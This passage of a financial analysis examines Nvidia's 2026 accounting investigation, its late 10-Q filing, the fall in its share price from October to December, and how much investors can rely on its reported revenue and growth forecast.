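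Luria told MarketWatch that the statement "appears to remove the bigger risk", meaning a correction of past results (*Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed*, 2026). The accounting analyst Olga Usvyatsky said the material weakness was expected and called the notice "unusually informative". A company trying to hide a problem would probably have written a vaguer notice.

Still, the statement is Nvidia's own conclusion, and its investigation isn't over. The statement also covers only accounts Nvidia had already issued. The October figures come from a press release, and Nvidia could still revise them in its 10-Q. It intended to file the 10-Q within the permitted extension, which ran to 9 December, and News Made Clear found that it hadn't appeared by the 7th.

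Nvidia last missed a quarterly deadline in 2006, during a review of how it had granted stock options to employees. It later corrected its accounts for fiscal 2004 to 2006. The precedent is worrying but limited, because the 2006 review was about an accounting error from the start, while the present one began with executives' relationships. The earlier correction also concerned the cost of paying staff, not sales, and Nvidia said it had no material effect on its fiscal 2007 results.

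Only a large error in Nvidia's revenue figures would undermine the growth forecast. If Nvidia had overstated fiscal 2027 revenue by 1 percent, correcting the error would lower that year's figure by about $4 billion and the revenue implied by 75 percent growth by about $7 billion. Nvidia has recently beaten its quarterly forecasts by 5 percent.

### The share price since September

Nvidia's shares rose after Huang's remark in September, then lost almost half their value between early October and late November. Some of the prices in the table are estimates based on reported percentage changes. AiSeek's *Nvidia shares fall more than 14% in a day* (2026) gives the October high and the price on 20 November.

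| Date | Share price | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 17 September | $219 | Huang's remark in Scotland |
| 6 October | $243 | Record high |
| 20 November | $125.50, down 14 percent | Reuters report on the SEC's accounting inquiry |
| 23 November | About $168 at midday, up 34 percent | Huang's reinstatement |
| 4 December | About $134, down 7.8 percent | Report that the 10-Q would be late |
| 7 December | About $125 at its lowest, down 7 percent | First trading day after the notice |

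The scandal can't explain the whole fall. Dina describes a seven-week slide, the longest since 2008, that had cost shareholders $2.6 trillion by 20 November, so it began about a month before the board opened its investigation. Most of the loss came before 17 November, when the press first reported the SEC's inquiry. The shares fell a little over 20 percent that week, so they were at roughly $157 the Friday before, already $86 below the record. Investors had probably become more worried about AI spending in general, as they had after Alphabet's results in October.

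Concern about the accounts has clearly added to the fall in Nvidia's shares. On 20 November, they were down about 6 percent before Reuters published its report on the accounting and about 13 percent afterwards, according to the passage Slashdot quotes. The drop on 4 December followed a Semafor report that the filing would be late. Three days earlier, Kress had said demand still exceeded supply. S&P Global Ratings had also put Nvidia's credit rating on watch for a possible downgrade, citing weaknesses in management and board oversight.

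Good news about demand, by contrast, had little effect. When Nvidia beat its forecast and raised the next one on 17 November, its shares rose only about 2 percent in after-hours trading. Similar news in August had lifted them almost 9 percent. Investors may no longer have fully believed the company's statements about demand, or they may have been worried about who would run Nvidia.

The rise on 23 November may have reflected relief about sales as well as governance, even though the board announced nothing about orders or supply. Nolan reports that some investors had feared Nvidia's support for other AI companies would weaken or collapse without Huang. Many of those companies buy Nvidia's chips, so his absence could have reduced its sales.

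Other companies' share prices support this explanation. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, rose 6.8 percent that day. Nvidia's gain could have contributed only a small part of that increase, because the index gives more weight to companies with higher share prices and Nvidia's is fairly low. Unless there was other good news that day, investors must have thought Huang's return would help many companies besides Nvidia.

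At about $134, a share cost less than nine times the earnings analysts had forecast in September for fiscal 2028, down from 14 times then. It cost about 12 times earnings at the October quarter's annual rate, which would be a modest price even if those earnings never grew. Shareholders must doubt the reported profits, expect them to fall after a year or two, or want a large discount for the uncertainty. The share price can't show which, but it would clearly be higher if shareholders were confident that Nvidia would grow 75 percent next year and then keep the gains.

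### How the record compares with the doubts

Nvidia's reported revenue still deserves a good deal of trust, because other companies' accounts provide a partial check on it. The hyperscalers report their own capital spending and have their own auditors. Nvidia's reported sales to them for the October quarter were well below what the four largest spent at about the same time. Nvidia could not easily exaggerate those sales by much without creating a visible mismatch.

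Outsiders can't check the other $47.5 billion of data-centre sales nearly as well. Many of the buyers are private companies that publish few accounts, and Nvidia has invested in some of them or backed their leases. An undisclosed relationship or an unusual payment term would be easier to miss in these sales. Nvidia's growth forecast also depends heavily on these customers.

The weaknesses Nvidia has disclosed justify a wider range around the revenue forecast, especially on the low side, but give no specific reason to lower the forecast itself. Auditors don't check forecasts even when a company's controls are sound, so investors have always relied on Nvidia's managers to pass on bad news promptly. Nvidia says its senior managers withheld information that its policies required them to report, and its staff failed to pass some warnings to the people who needed them. Investors would be relying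 on the same managers to tell them if a large customer began to cut its orders for late 2027.
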